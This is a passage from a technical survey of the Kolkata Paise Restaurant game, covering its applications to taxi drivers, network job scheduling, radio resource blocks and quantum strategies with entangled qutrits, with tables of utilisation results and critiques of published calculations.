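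Route planning does not affect any of these numbers, because the formula assumes that every order of the restaurants is equally likely to be an agent's tour and so does not include distances. Planning matters only because it makes a second or third stop possible.

It can also make matters worse, because agents who start near one another and dislike walking will plan similar tours and collide again at the second stop. If everyone follows the same loop in the same direction but joins it at a random point, two stops give 0.729 and three give 0.776, by the calculation used earlier for the fair rule. If everyone joins at the same point, only m agents eat. An agent with time for three stops doesn't need a loop through a thousand restaurants anyway, only a few restaurants close together.

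Under this procedure, agents may keep returning to a restaurant they dislike because it once served them. Kastampolidou and colleagues suggest restarting the game from time to time but leave studying the effect to future work. Based on the table, a restart with three-stop tours would leave 20% of agents hungry that day and 4% the next.

### Drivers, customers and districts

Taxi drivers who fail to find a passenger can also try again nearby. *The Vehicle for Hire Problem*, a 2017 workshop paper by Martin and Karaenke, adapts the restaurant game to model drivers who decide for themselves where to look for customers. They cite figures suggesting that taxis are idle 25–50% of the time in most cities with data, while in other cities about one passenger in three waits more than 20 minutes, so some drivers are evidently in the wrong places.

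| Restaurant game | Vehicle hire |
|---|---|
| Agent | Driver |
| Restaurant with one meal | Customer who wants one ride |
| No equivalent | District with several customers, any of whom its drivers can pick up |
| Value of the meal, the same for everyone | Fare minus costs, which depend partly on the driver |
| Evening | Round in which every driver chooses once |

There are 1,000 drivers and 1,000 customers in 200 districts. Each customer is in a random district, with an average of five customers per district. A driver aims for one customer, drives to that customer's district and can pick up anybody there, but cannot go on to another district in the same round. If a district has more drivers than customers, the surplus drivers earn nothing.

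Every fare is 1, and the cost of a ride is the average of two random numbers between 0 and 1. One depends on the customer and is the same for all drivers. The other represents the driver's distance from the district. Drivers therefore partly agree about which customers are best, whereas players in the restaurant game agree completely about which restaurants are best.

The districts alone raise the utilisation of random choice from 63.2% to 83.0%. If a district has c customers and attracts c drivers on average, a fraction c^c e^(−c)/c! of its customers get no ride. This fraction falls from 37% for one customer to 18% for five and 4% for a hundred, because chance differences between the numbers of drivers and customers are proportionally smaller in a large district. Averaging over the random sizes of the districts gives the 83.0%.

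Part of the gain, though, depends on drivers knowing how many customers are waiting in each district. They pick a customer at random, not a district, so a district with twice as many customers attracts twice as many drivers. If they chose among districts with equal probability, utilisation would be about 75%.

### What the simulations found

Martin's (2019) thesis, *Extending Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem to Dynamic Matching in Mobility Markets*, adds preferences and districts to the restaurant game one at a time, which shows the effect of each. Martin calculated some of the results and simulated others. The last two columns are for the full model, and their values match those in the 2017 paper.

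| Rule | Restaurant game | Partly shared preferences, no districts | Independent preferences, districts | Partly shared preferences, districts | Average payoff, last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.2% | 63.2% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0.415 |
| Always go for the favourite | 0.1% | 7.7% | 83.0% | 30.6% | 0.240 |
| Go for the favourite after a success | 43.3% | 45.5% | 85.2% | 57.0% | 0.357 |
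| One-period repetition | 55.8% | 56.6% | 93.6% | 73.9% | 0.457 |
| Favourite up to capacity, others elsewhere | 63.2% | 63.8% | 89.8% | 78.5% | 0.438 |
| Strict crowd avoidance | 45.7% | 45.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.249 |
| Crowd-avoiding rule | 73.5% | 73.5% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.469 |

In the districts version of the crowd-avoiding rule, drivers return to their district if it had enough customers for all of them. Otherwise, each returns with a probability equal to the number of customers divided by the number of drivers. This is the only rule that beats random choice in every column.

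"Favourite up to capacity" is one of four related rules that Martin added. Drivers use the same probability to share out places at their favourite district, and those who stay away pick at random among customers who are nobody's first choice. Each driver must therefore know how many others prefer each customer. If the drivers who stay away go to their second choice instead, utilisation drops to 36.7%, partly because one driver's second choice is often another's first.

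How much drivers agree matters more than any other feature of the preference rules. When their tastes are independent, drivers who always go for their favourite customer spread out as well as drivers who choose at random, and earn more on average (0.495 against 0.415). But if their tastes partly coincide, the same rule leaves almost 70% of customers without a ride. Martin concludes that a market works better if drivers care more about the distance to a customer, which differs from driver to driver, and less about the fare.

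The 73.5% for the crowd-avoiding rule in the restaurant game is lower than the 80% found in other simulations. Martin attributes the difference to crowds of three or more, which the usual derivation of the 80% ignores, but including them still gives 79.6%. In Martin's simulation, 3.4% of restaurants had three agents and 0.4% had four. The rule produces almost exactly these percentages on the third evening, when f is 0.73, so Martin probably stopped the runs too early or included the first few evenings in the average. If the simulations with districts were run the same way, the 93.8% is also too low.

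Martin also obtained 55.8% for one-period repetition, where Chakrabarti and colleagues had 77%. Martin's figure agrees with the 56% that follows from taking the rule literally.

Neither work compares these payoffs with what a planner could achieve. If all 1,000 customers get a ride, the part of the cost that depends on the customer averages 0.5 whoever drives them. The distance part can be close to zero, since each driver has 200 districts to choose from and some are very near. The average payoff would therefore be about 0.75. The crowd-avoiding rule carries 94% of customers but earns only 0.469 per driver, because its drivers ignore distance. The best rule in the table therefore falls much further short of the planner in payoff than in utilisation.

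Most of the rules also fail among selfish drivers, because a driver can gain by breaking them. Martin gives two examples from the restaurant game. If everyone else chooses at random, an agent who always goes to the best restaurant gets twice the average payoff. If everyone else follows strict crowd avoidance, an agent who goes to a restaurant that had a customer yesterday is certain to eat.

### What the vehicle model leaves out

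All the data are synthetic. Neither work uses records of real trips, and neither reports how long passengers wait, although Biswas and colleagues list waiting time among the aims of this research. Both acknowledge that the model simplifies several features of real markets:

- **Position.** A driver's distance to each district stays the same from round to round, as if every trip began at the garage. In practice a driver ends each trip wherever the passenger wanted to go, so returning to yesterday's district has a cost. The crowd-avoiding rule depends on returning, so this probably lowers its payoff more than that of random choice.
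- **Demand.** Customers always equal drivers in number. In reality, demand changes with the time of day, and customers who get no ride either wait, which adds to demand in the next round, or leave.
- **Hot spots.** The model spreads customers at random over the districts, whereas airports and railway stations attract far more than residential streets do.
- **Timing.** All drivers choose at the same moment, but real trips vary in length. A driver with a passenger cannot take part in the next round, and one who comes back later has outdated information.

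The last point counts against every rule that relies on memory. Martin and Karaenke suggest that rules without memory may be better where drivers and customers come and go quickly, but they had not tested this.

### Models that solve for an equilibrium

Martin and Karaenke give every driver the same rule and measure the result. Other researchers start from what drivers want and work out the behaviour that no driver would gain by changing. With thousands of drivers, they can do this by finding a mean-field equilibrium, in which each driver responds as well as possible to the overall distribution of drivers, treating it as fixed, and the responses together produce that same distribution. The crowd-avoiding rule is not an equilibrium, because an agent in a crowd does better by returning than by moving.

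Yang, Iyer and Frazier published two papers of this kind, *Mean Field Equilibria for Competitive Exploration in Resource Sharing Settings* in 2016 and *Mean Field Equilibria for Resource Competition in Spatial Settings* in 2018. According to Martin, the first is about whether an agent should stay at its current location or move to another when locations have different capacities. New agents who know nothing about the game replace old ones at random times. The paper proves there is an equilibrium in which agents stay until the crowd passes a threshold and then leave with some probability. This resembles the crowd-avoiding rule, except that the threshold follows from the agents' interests.

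Martin calls the 2016 model a generalisation of the restaurant game, and Biswas and colleagues list the 2018 paper among the game's extensions. Both descriptions fit the setting, in which many agents choose among many places with limited capacity, but the question is different. The learning rules aim for high utilisation, though agents may have a reason to depart from them. In a mean-field equilibrium agents have no such reason, but utilisation may be low.

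Zhang (2023), in *Ride-hail vehicle routing (RIVER) as a congestion game*, models drivers who plan several moves ahead according to the reward they expect in each zone. Competition affects their chance of meeting a passenger after cruising in a zone for one period. Zhang derives that chance from a physical model of the search, with separate versions for street hailing and for hailing by app, and fits it to simulated data. The solution is a Wardrop equilibrium, a concept from road traffic in which no driver can do better by taking another route. The model resembles the restaurant game, but it replaces the random draw among n agents with a more realistic search, and its drivers neither learn from the previous day's crowds nor follow a fixed rule.

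An equilibrium can leave many customers without a ride. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two zones. Zone A has 60 passengers who each pay 10, and zone B has 40 who each pay 5. If all the drivers go to A, each has a 60% chance of finding a passenger and earns 6 on average. A driver who moved to B would earn only 5, so nobody moves, and the 40 passengers in B get no ride. The drivers earn 600 in total, but would earn 800 if 60 went to A and 40 to B.

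The platform could pay drivers extra for trips in B, as ride-hailing firms do when they raise prices in busy areas. At 7.5 a trip, 20 drivers would move to B, since the other 80 would then also expect 7.5 each. To bring in all 40, the platform would have to pay 10, the same as in A. Martin and Karaenke see their work as a basis for designing such incentives.

### What a dispatcher makes unnecessary

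Hardly any of this is needed when a platform assigns trips and drivers accept them. *A Dynamic VRP variant*, a competition problem from DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University, describes such a case. One operator controls a fleet of identical vehicles. The operator can assign each incoming request to a vehicle, reject it or wait, and also decides where to send idle vehicles. The aim is to maximise profit over 24 hours.

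Two vehicles never compete for one passenger here, so the operator doesn't need a rule for avoiding crowds, time for the system to settle, or a way to make drivers comply. Assigning drivers in a single round is as easy as central assignment in the restaurant game. The remaining difficulty is uncertainty about future requests, which the restaurant game leaves out because the same meals are available every evening.

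Martin cites a calculation by Alonso-Mora and colleagues that 3,000 shared vehicles could replace New York City's 13,000 taxis. Some of that reduction comes from passengers sharing rides rather than from better positioning. Martin adds that only a dispatcher, not a single driver, can use the method.

A platform can match passengers to nearby drivers without employing them, so Martin and Karaenke go too far when they rule out central control for present-day firms because the drivers are self-employed. Drivers still decide where to wait between trips, and the restaurant game applies best to that decision. It also describes street hailing, where no platform is involved. Martin expects self-driving cars to end the market in its present form, and a firm that owned such a fleet could send every car wherever it liked.

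## Assigning jobs and radio slots in networks and the Internet of Things

A dispatcher can direct a taxi fleet because a trip takes many minutes and messaging a driver takes almost no time. In a computer network, a job may take a millisecond, and asking a central scheduler where to send it can take just as long. Engineers therefore have a reason to let each machine choose for itself, and some have used the restaurant game to study how machines can do this.

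### Translating the game

| Restaurant game | Clients and servers | Radio devices |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Client computer | Device with a message to send |
| Restaurant | Server | Resource block, a slice of the radio channel that carries one message at a time |
| Evening | Time slice | Time slot |
| Several agents arrive | The server takes one job and refuses the others | The signals interfere and every message fails |
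| Service rule | One-served | All-fail |

The last row has the largest effect on the results. Under the crowd-avoiding rule, 80% of restaurants have a customer, but only 62% have exactly one. A radio network that used this rule, with as many devices as blocks, would get messages through on 62% of its blocks, compared with 37% for random choice. The greedy version offers no improvement on radio, because no device gets through in a collision, so there is no winner to return to the same block.

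A radio device also rarely has a count of the others it collided with, so it can't calculate 1/n. Leaving with probability 1/2 works nearly as well. By the thresholds described earlier, a large network in which every colliding device moves settles only if it has more than two blocks per device. If colliding devices move with probability 1/2 instead, about a third more blocks than devices is enough.

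Some radio systems fall between the two service rules. *Distributed Wireless Resource Management in the Internet of Things* (Park, 2020) describes receivers that can separate signals arriving at different power levels. A block then resembles a restaurant with several meals, and colliding signals are lost only if they arrive at similar strength.

### Clients that know only their own results

Chakrabarti and Ghosh study the one-served case, with equal numbers of clients and servers. They assume that looking up what every other client did would be impractical in a short time slice, so each client knows only which of its own requests succeeded. As described earlier, clients who copy or average one another's probabilities reach 63%, and clients who keep returning to the same server after their first success reach 80%.

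To get past 80%, they let clients learn from failure too. Each client keeps a probability for every server, starting at 1/N. After a success, it raises the probability of that server by a fixed step and lowers the others in proportion. After a failure, it does the reverse. In a second version, a success moves the server's probability a fixed fraction of the way to 1, and a failure cuts it by the same fraction. The probabilities then never reach 0 or 1, so a client always has some chance of trying another server.

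Chakrabarti and Ghosh simulated 1,000 clients for 100,000 time slices, with steps and fractions between 0.001 and 0.1, and found that both versions exceeded 80% in the long run. Even with a step of 0.1, the largest they tried, a client that has succeeded once returns to that server only about one time in ten. With a step of 1, the first version is almost the same as the rule that every successful agent returns and every hungry agent moves, which reaches 92% by the tenth evening. Small steps are still useful if requests sometimes fail for reasons other than a collision, because one failure then does not make a client leave a server it has to itself.

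Waiting times that ruled out some methods for restaurants matter less in networks. Under the greedy crowd-avoiding rule, a thousand agents need nine years to fill every restaurant at one round per day, but only 3.3 seconds if each round lasts a millisecond.

Another of their strategies imitates Pólya's urn, a model in which drawing a colour makes the same colour more likely next time. Clients act as if a server that has accepted them is more likely to accept them again, although servers actually choose among clients at random. A setting m controls how strongly clients react to being accepted, and after one success a client returns with a probability of about m/N. At m = 0 clients choose servers at random, and at large m the strategy becomes the rule of returning for good. A failure never lowers a client's preference for a server, so two clients can become attached to the same one.

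Chakrabarti and Ghosh also mixed clients that learn with clients that choose at random. They found that the learners always did better than the population average, and concluded that a client should learn even if others do not. But a single learner gains nothing if everyone else chooses at random in every slice, because it has the same 63% chance at every server, whatever it remembers. Learners gain because they come to avoid one another, much like members of a dining club, so the gain is small when there are few of them.

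### Devices that watch their neighbours

In a 2017 conference paper, Taehyeun Park and Walid Saad applied the game to the Internet of Things, the network of sensors, meters and appliances that send short messages. Park's dissertation describes the model in full. About 1,000 or 2,000 devices are scattered at random in a square 20 metres wide. In each slot, a device has a message to send with probability 1% or 5%. The devices share only five resource blocks, and if two transmit on the same block, neither message gets through.

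A device that sends a message once in a hundred slots learns little from its own record. Park's devices therefore watch others. Each one knows which blocks its neighbours within a certain range used in the previous slot, and whether their messages got through. Each device also ranks the blocks by signal quality, and in the simulations neighbours have similar rankings. A device with a message then follows these rules:

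1. If any neighbour failed, choose at random among blocks ranked no higher than the ones on which neighbours failed.
2. If no neighbour failed but some succeeded, choose at random among blocks ranked no lower than the ones they used.
3. If no neighbour sent anything, choose at random but favour the better blocks.

Park reports a gain over random choice of about 7% at the lower density and almost threefold at the higher one, when devices send 1% of the time. The 7% is relative, since the share of blocks that carried a message rose from about 27% to 28.8%. The table gives the best result for each setting. The figures for random choice come from the formula λe^(−λ), where λ is the number of transmitting devices per block. The last two columns are calculated for two simpler rules, explained below.

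| Devices sending per slot, on average | Random choice | Park's rule at its best range | Fixed bias towards one block | Some devices hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.1% | 28.8% | 29.7% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 36.8% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 26.7% | 29.4% | 36.8% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 26.0% | 29.4% | 36.8% |

If 100 devices all transmit on five blocks, at most four messages can get through, which happens when four devices have a block each and the other 96 collide on the fifth. Park's rule moves the network towards this arrangement because devices that hear of failures move to lower-ranked blocks, leaving the better ones less busy. The best hearing range was between 2 and 3.2 metres, which gives a device roughly one to three neighbours that sent something in the previous slot. If devices can hear much further, nearly all of them hear of a failure, crowd onto the worst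 blocks and do worse than if they chose at random.

Devices could get the same benefit without watching anyone. If they know that about ten of them will transmit, each device can choose any given one of four blocks with probability 1/10 and the fifth with probability 6/10. Each of the four blocks then gets one device on average, and 29.7% of all blocks carry a message, slightly more than under Park's rule. The same method gives 29.4% in the busier settings.

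Devices do better still by staying silent than by transmitting on a hopeless block. If each of the ten devices stays silent with probability ½, the five blocks average one device each, and 36.8% of blocks carry a message. Radio engineers have long used this kind of random silence. The restaurant game has no such option because everyone goes to a restaurant every evening, which does no harm under the one-served rule but reduces the number of successes under the all-fail rule. The devices need an estimate of the traffic, which the base station could broadcast.

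Park also proves that when more devices transmit than there are blocks, any arrangement with at least one device on every block is a Nash equilibrium. These equilibria include the best arrangement, but also one in which ten devices share five blocks in pairs, where every transmission fails but no device could succeed by moving. Equilibrium is therefore a poor indicator of how well the network performs, as Park acknowledges.

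### Keeping information fresh

In another chapter, Park measures a network by its age of information, which is how old each device's latest message is when the base station uses it. *Centralized and Distributed Age of Information Minimization with non-linear Aging Functions* (2021) treats the same problem. It also notes that colliding devices do not get the random draw that, in the original game, decides which customer at a crowded restaurant is served.

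Park proposes changing the crowd-avoiding rule so that devices leaving a block choose only among blocks that nobody used in the previous slot. With 50 devices, 50 blocks and every device transmitting, 98% of blocks carried a message, compared with 37% for random choice.

That result assumes that only 1% of messages fail because of a weak signal. If 3% fail this way, the share drops to 92%, and at 5% it drops to 88%. A device cannot tell a weak signal from a collision, so after a failure it may abandon a block that it had to itself. The learning rules for restaurants don't have this problem, because a customer who is alone at a restaurant always gets served.

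Most of the gain disappears when devices outnumber blocks. With 200 devices, of which about a third become active in each slot, Park's rule filled 41% of blocks usefully and random choice 35%. When half of the 200 devices became active in each slot, the average age of information was 145 under the crowd-avoiding rule, even with full information, and 6 under a central scheduler that gave blocks to the devices whose information was about to become oldest. Even with 50 devices and 50 blocks, the scheduler did about eight times better when signals often failed. Park argues for the distributed rule because some networks cannot have a base station direct every device.

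Park also tests a fixed arrangement in which devices rank themselves by the age of their information, and those with the oldest information take agreed blocks. This arrangement uses every block and resembles turn-taking by debt, since the device that has waited longest goes first. But each device must know the age of every other device's information.

### Methods built without the restaurant game

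The learning method of Cigler and Faltings suits radio better than any rule designed for restaurants, because radio devices can stay silent and a collision destroys every message involved. A device that collides gives up its claim with some probability. A silent device listens to a random channel and claims it if it is free. Each channel ends up with one device, and the remaining devices stay silent.

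To share the channels more fairly, all devices also receive a random number at the start of every slot, and they learn a separate allocation for each number. With 100 devices, 50 channels and only one number, half the devices would never send anything. With 100 numbers, each device would have a channel for about 50 of them, give or take five. The number carries no instructions, so the base station needs no information about the devices.

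*Cognitive Hierarchy Theory for Distributed Resource Allocation in the Internet of Things* (2017) argues that a device cannot compute its best reply in a Nash equilibrium without knowing what the others do. The learning rules for restaurants avoid this problem because agents reach an arrangement by trial and error. The cognitive hierarchy method instead assumes that devices reason to different depths, and that each responds to others that reason less deeply. This suits a network that contains both phones and cheap sensors. The 2017 paper reports that in simulations with up to 10,000 devices, more than 96% received the quality of service they needed, and the machine-type devices used 78% less energy than if all devices had received equal time. These measures are closer to what a network operator wants than the share of blocks in use. *A game-theoretic learning approach to QoE-driven resource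 allocation* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) likewise judges a channel allocation by each device's delay.

When servers differ, engineers often use a matching game, in which both sides have preferences. Picano, Hoang and Nguyen (2025), in *A Matching Game for LLM Layer Deployment in Heterogeneous Edge Networks*, spread the layers of a large language model over several small computers near the user. Each layer ranks the computers, and each computer ranks the layers. The algorithm produces a stable matching, meaning that no layer and computer both prefer each other to their present partners. Matching improved on the Kolkata game, used only for comparison, by up to about 10%. That is plausible because the computers differ in speed and the layers must run in order, whereas restaurants in the Kolkata game have no preferences among customers. Picano and Fantacci (2025), in *Efficient Task Offloading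 and Resource Allocation in an Intelligent UAV-MEC System*, also use matching, to assign computing tasks, channels and drones to crowded areas.

### What the model leaves out

The restaurant game gives engineers simple baselines, rules that need very little information, and thresholds for the spare capacity a network needs to settle. Three features of real networks limit its use.

Most of the learning rules give each agent a regular place. This suits devices that send constantly, such as the clients in Chakrabarti and Ghosh's model, which make a request in every slice, but it wastes capacity when traffic is bursty. If 1,000 devices each send 1% of the time, regular places would take 1,000 blocks, of which about ten would be busy in any slot. Even a perfect arrangement would leave 99% of the capacity unused.

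Those clients also send jobs that all take exactly one time slice. If jobs vary in length, a client that returns to a server after a success may find it still working on that client's previous job. Real servers can also keep a queue, so a job that arrives at a busy server waits instead of being refused. Clients then commonly ask two randomly chosen servers how busy they are and pick the less busy one, which makes long queues much rarer than choosing one server at random. This method needs no learning, but the client must wait for replies before sending the job.

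**Devices joining and leaving.** A device that leaves frees a block, but one that joins may collide with a device that has already settled on one. Suppose colliding devices toss a coin to decide whether to move. By the calculation used earlier for pairs, a newcomer to a large network with half its blocks in use causes about four failed messages in total before every device has its own block again. With 70% in use, the total is about 28. It grows without limit as the share in use approaches the 75% threshold, so a network that expects newcomers needs to keep well over a quarter of its blocks free.

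## Quantum versions of the game

In the quantum versions of the game, the agents share a set of entangled particles before they choose, much as the radio devices in Cigler and Faltings's method use a common random number to share channels fairly. Most of this work covers a single evening with three agents and three restaurants, so the agents cannot learn from earlier evenings. Sharif and Heydari (2011), in *Quantum solution to a three player Kolkata restaurant problem using entangled qutrits*, found that the particles raise each agent's chance of eating from 4/9 to 2/3. The calculation is correct, but a referee who assigns each agent a different restaurant can raise the chance to 1.

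### Qutrits, entanglement and the protocol

A qutrit is a physical system that shows one of three levels, 0, 1 or 2, when measured. Before the measurement, each level has an amplitude, which can be pictured as an arrow whose squared length is the probability of finding that level. Several arrows can contribute to the same result, and they cancel if they point in opposite directions, whereas ordinary probabilities can only add up.

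Qutrits are entangled if describing each one separately doesn't fully describe their joint state. Agents who measure entangled qutrits far apart can get correlated results, but they can't use the results to send messages. As Dahl and Landsburg (2011) point out in *Quantum Strategies*, nothing one agent does changes the probabilities of what another sees.

The game has four steps:

1. A referee prepares three entangled qutrits in a known state and gives one to each agent.
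2. From then on, nobody may communicate.
3. Each agent applies an operation to its own qutrit, which changes the amplitudes without measuring them. The choice of operation is the agent's strategy.
4. Each agent measures its qutrit and goes to the restaurant with that number.

Sharif and Heydari assume that all three agents apply the same operation, because they have no way to agree on different ones. They also require that agents still be able to play the ordinary game, by using one of three operations that shift every level by 0, 1 or 2 places. The payoffs are then the same as without qutrits.

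### Three agents and three restaurants

Under the all-fail rule, an agent receives 1 if it is alone at its restaurant and 0 otherwise. If everyone chooses at random, each of the other two agents goes elsewhere with probability 2/3, so the expected payoff is 4/9.

The referee prepares the state

(|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩)/√3

in which all three qutrits have the same level, and each level is equally likely. Agents who measured at once would always meet at one restaurant and get nothing.

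Sharif and Heydari searched over the eight angles that define an operation and found one that gives a payoff of 2/3. The discrete Fourier transform, a standard operation, gives the same payoff and makes the reason easier to see. It turns each level into an equal combination of all three, with the arrows pointing in different directions. Every outcome then receives three contributions, one from each term of the starting state. If the agents' restaurant numbers add up to a multiple of three, the contributions point the same way and reinforce one another. Otherwise they point 120 degrees apart and cancel.

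Nine of the 27 outcomes have nonzero probability, and they are equally likely. In six of them the agents are at restaurants 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and in the other three they are all at the same restaurant. For outcomes with two agents together and one alone, the amplitudes cancel. All three agents therefore eat with probability 2/3, and otherwise nobody does.

Sharif and Heydari show that an agent's payoff falls if it changes its operation slightly. Their result doesn't cover large changes, but those don't help either. Suppose agent A's qutrit shows 0. The other two agents are then at restaurants 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and both at restaurant 0 with probability 1/3. A wins with probability 2/3 by going to restaurant 0 and 1/3 by going to restaurant 1 or 2. A already has all the information it can get about the others from its qutrit, so no other operation does better.

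The gain depends on how strongly the qutrits are entangled. If the three terms of the starting state have amplitudes a, b and c instead of equal ones, the same operation gives a payoff of

[4 + 2(ab + bc + ca)]/9

The payoff is 2/3 when the starting state has three equal terms, 5/9 when it has two, and 4/9 when it has one and therefore no entanglement. In *Strategies in a Symmetric Quantum Kolkata Restaurant Problem*, Sharif and Heydari (2012) searched for the best operation for each of 400 starting states, and the payoff again peaked at equal amplitudes. The payoff also depends on the freedom to vary complex phases. With operations restricted to real numbers, the best payoff Sharif and Heydari found was 40/81, or about 0.494.

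### The gain under the one-served rule

Some later papers mix up the service rules. *Stochastic Learning in Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Chakrabarti, Rajak and Sinha, 2022) describes the one-served rule but calculates payoffs with the all-fail rule. *Three-player quantum Kolkata restaurant problem under decoherence* (Ramzan, 2011) does the same.

The result depends heavily on which rule is used. Under the one-served rule, one agent eats when all three choose the same restaurant, so the quantum scheme gives each agent a 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 7/9 chance of eating, compared with 19/27 for random choice.

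| How the agents choose | Chance that all three eat | Payoff, all-fail rule | Payoff, one-served rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently at random | 22% | 0.444 | 0.704 |
| Entangled qutrits, best operation | 67% | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| Slips from a shuffled set | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The reported gain of 50% therefore shrinks to about 11% under the rule that most work on the Kolkata game uses.

### What noise does

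Real particles are never in exactly the intended state. If the referee's state is a mixture of the intended state, with weight f, and pure noise, with weight 1 − f, the payoff in Sharif and Heydari's version becomes 2(2 + f)/9. The gain over the classical payoff of 4/9 is therefore proportional to f.

Ramzan studies noise that acts on each qutrit separately, with a strength p that rises from 0 towards 1 the longer the qutrit is exposed. Phase damping shifts the phases of the qutrit's amplitudes without changing their sizes, depolarising noise randomises its state, and amplitude damping makes it drop to level 0. Ramzan also lists two kinds of flip, but the operators printed for the phase flip are identical to those for amplitude damping. The 2022 paper repeats these operators.

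According to Ramzan, amplitude damping is the most harmful when noise is weak, depolarising noise is the most harmful at higher levels, and amplitude damping is again the most harmful at p = 1. The effect also depends on when the noise occurs, as the payoffs below show. These follow from Ramzan's definitions for a perfect starting state under the all-fail rule, where random choice gives a payoff of 0.44.

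| Noise, and when it strikes | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase damping, on the way to the agents | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Phase damping, just before measurement | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Depolarising noise, at either time | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Amplitude damping, on the way to the agents | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Amplitude damping, just before measurement | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0 |

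Phase damping does not reduce the payoff at p = 1, which Ramzan calls maximum decoherence. In this model, p is the probability that a qutrit undergoes a particular phase shift. At p = 1 all three qutrits undergo it and the shifts cancel, so the damage is greatest at p = ½. Ramzan's equations place the noise after the agents' operations, where phase damping could not change the payoff. But Ramzan also describes its effect as symmetrical around p = ½, which fits noise that acts before those operations.

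Ramzan states that noise leaves the equilibrium unchanged. This is false for phase damping on the way to the agents if p is between about 0.26 and 0.74. At p = ½, an agent who follows the scheme gets 0.417, but one who instead goes to the next restaurant in the numbering gets 0.458.

### More than three agents

*Many-player entangled state solutions in game theory problems* (Yarlagadda, 2009) describes a scheme for any number of agents. It uses electrons in a strong magnetic field, in an integer quantum Hall state. Each of the N electrons has a different angular momentum from 0 to N − 1, and all N! ways of distributing these values are equally likely. Each agent measures one electron and goes to the restaurant with that number, so everybody eats. Chakrabarti, Rajak and Sinha overlooked this scheme when they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet tried to extend the quantum game beyond one evening,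 three players and three choices.

The same method could direct a crowd out of a stadium. If 10,000 people choose at random among ten exits that can each take 1,000, each exit has about an even chance of being overloaded. If each person instead measures an electron and uses the last digit of the result to choose an exit, exactly 1,000 people go to each.

Yarlagadda acknowledges that nobody has shown that the correlations in this state last over long distances and times. The equilibrium argument for the two-restaurant version also assumes that a diner decides whether to swap restaurants before seeing the measurement. A diner who measures first and finds the worse restaurant may do better by joining the other diner, so the scheme, like an ordinary assignment, is an equilibrium only if the best meal is worth less than twice the worst.

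Sharif and Heydari's method works much less well for larger groups. When five agents share a five-level version of the method's starting state and all apply the Fourier transform, their payoff under the all-fail rule rises only from 0.410 to 0.416. With seven agents, the gain is less than 0.0001. The method fixes only the total of the restaurant numbers, so any four of the five agents still choose independently. Other operations might do better.

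Sharif and Heydari knew of a better starting state for three agents, an antisymmetric one that contains only the six outcomes in which each agent is alone at a restaurant. With it, each agent gets a payoff of 1 just by measuring. But Sharif and Heydari thought this was uninteresting for game theory, because the results would be like those of a classical game with unrestricted communication.

### Slips of paper

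A referee who can distribute entangled particles could instead write 0, 1 and 2 on three slips of paper, shuffle them and privately give one to each agent. If each agent goes to the restaurant numbered on its slip, all three eat. As with central assignment, an agent who alone ignores its slip must join another agent, and does worse under either service rule if the restaurants are equally good.

This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted device privately recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by departing from it. The scheme works for any N. The referee could also reproduce the quantum result exactly by choosing two numbers at random and the third so that the total is a multiple of three, but more agents eat when the slips are simply shuffled.

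The referee also needs to hand out the numbered slips only once, because agents can keep their numbers and all move on by one restaurant each evening. But measurement uses up the entanglement, so the referee has to supply new qutrits every evening.

This is an instance of a wider objection that van Enk and Pike made in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games* (2002). They criticized a quantum version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The quantum version gives each player a third move, and if both use it they get the payoff of mutual cooperation. Van Enk and Pike point out that anyone can add this move to an ordinary payoff table and play the game without quantum mechanics, so the move solves a different game. They add that an entangled state gives players correlated random variables, which non-cooperative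 games forbid. *When quantum games can be played classically* (2018) defends their position.

Sharif and Heydari say they chose an entangled state for the restaurant game so that the agents could randomise in a correlated way, but they compare the result with agents who randomise independently. At least part of the gain could therefore come from the correlation alone. Similarly, in *Quantum-assisted Rendezvous on Graphs* (2024), where two players try to meet on a network, an extra particle raises the chance of winning by giving the players different roles, even though it is not entangled.

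Two general results show that the slips are not a special case. *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games* (2011) finds that in one-shot games where everyone knows all the payoffs, a classical correlated equilibrium can produce any distribution of outcomes that players reach in equilibrium with shared entanglement. Dahl and Landsburg likewise conclude that quantum equilibria are always correlated equilibria in games of full information, which include the restaurant game.

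### Replies to the objection

Sharif and Heydari (2012), in *An introduction to multi-player, multi-choice quantum games*, acknowledge that the referee's role is debated. They justify it on the grounds that the agents do not communicate while choosing their strategies. They consider the fair comparison to be with agents in the original game, who have no referee and can only randomise. But agents using paper slips do not communicate while choosing either, so the slips could be justified in the same way.

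Qutrits do better than numbered slips if the referee may hand out only matching objects. Three slips with the same number don't help agents who all follow the same rule, so their best payoff remains 4/9. Matching entangled qutrits raise it to 2/3. It's hard, though, to think of a reason why a referee would have to make the slips match.

A stronger reply is that a shared quantum state reduces the need to trust whoever assigns the restaurants. In *N-particle N-level Singlet States*, Cabello considers N people who must each take one of N tasks without anyone else learning who has which. If they draw slips, whoever shuffles them could rig the draw or read it. If they share the antisymmetric state instead, their numbers don't exist until they measure. They can also check the source by comparing results for a sample of the particles, which they then discard. This could matter if the restaurants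 are ranked and the referee might favor some agents. But the check requires the agents to talk to one another beforehand, and agents who can talk could also divide the restaurants among themselves. Secrecy is also of little use because everyone can see who is eating where.

Zhang's *Quantum Strategic Game Theory* (2010) compares the resources players must share instead of their payoffs. A single entangled pair of particles can produce some correlated equilibria that otherwise need many shared random bits as well as communication. This saves little in the restaurant problem, since telling a customer which of a thousand restaurants to visit takes only about ten bits.

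### Where entanglement does beat shared randomness

Entangled particles can give players an advantage when they have private information. In an example from Dahl and Landsburg, each of two players gets one of two questions at random, "Do you like cats?" or "Do you like dogs?". They win if their answers agree, unless both were asked about cats, in which case their answers must differ. Players with slips of prearranged answers can win at most 75% of the time, because no fixed set of answers works for all four combinations of questions. Players with entangled particles can win about 85% of the time by each choosing how to measure their particle based on the question they get.

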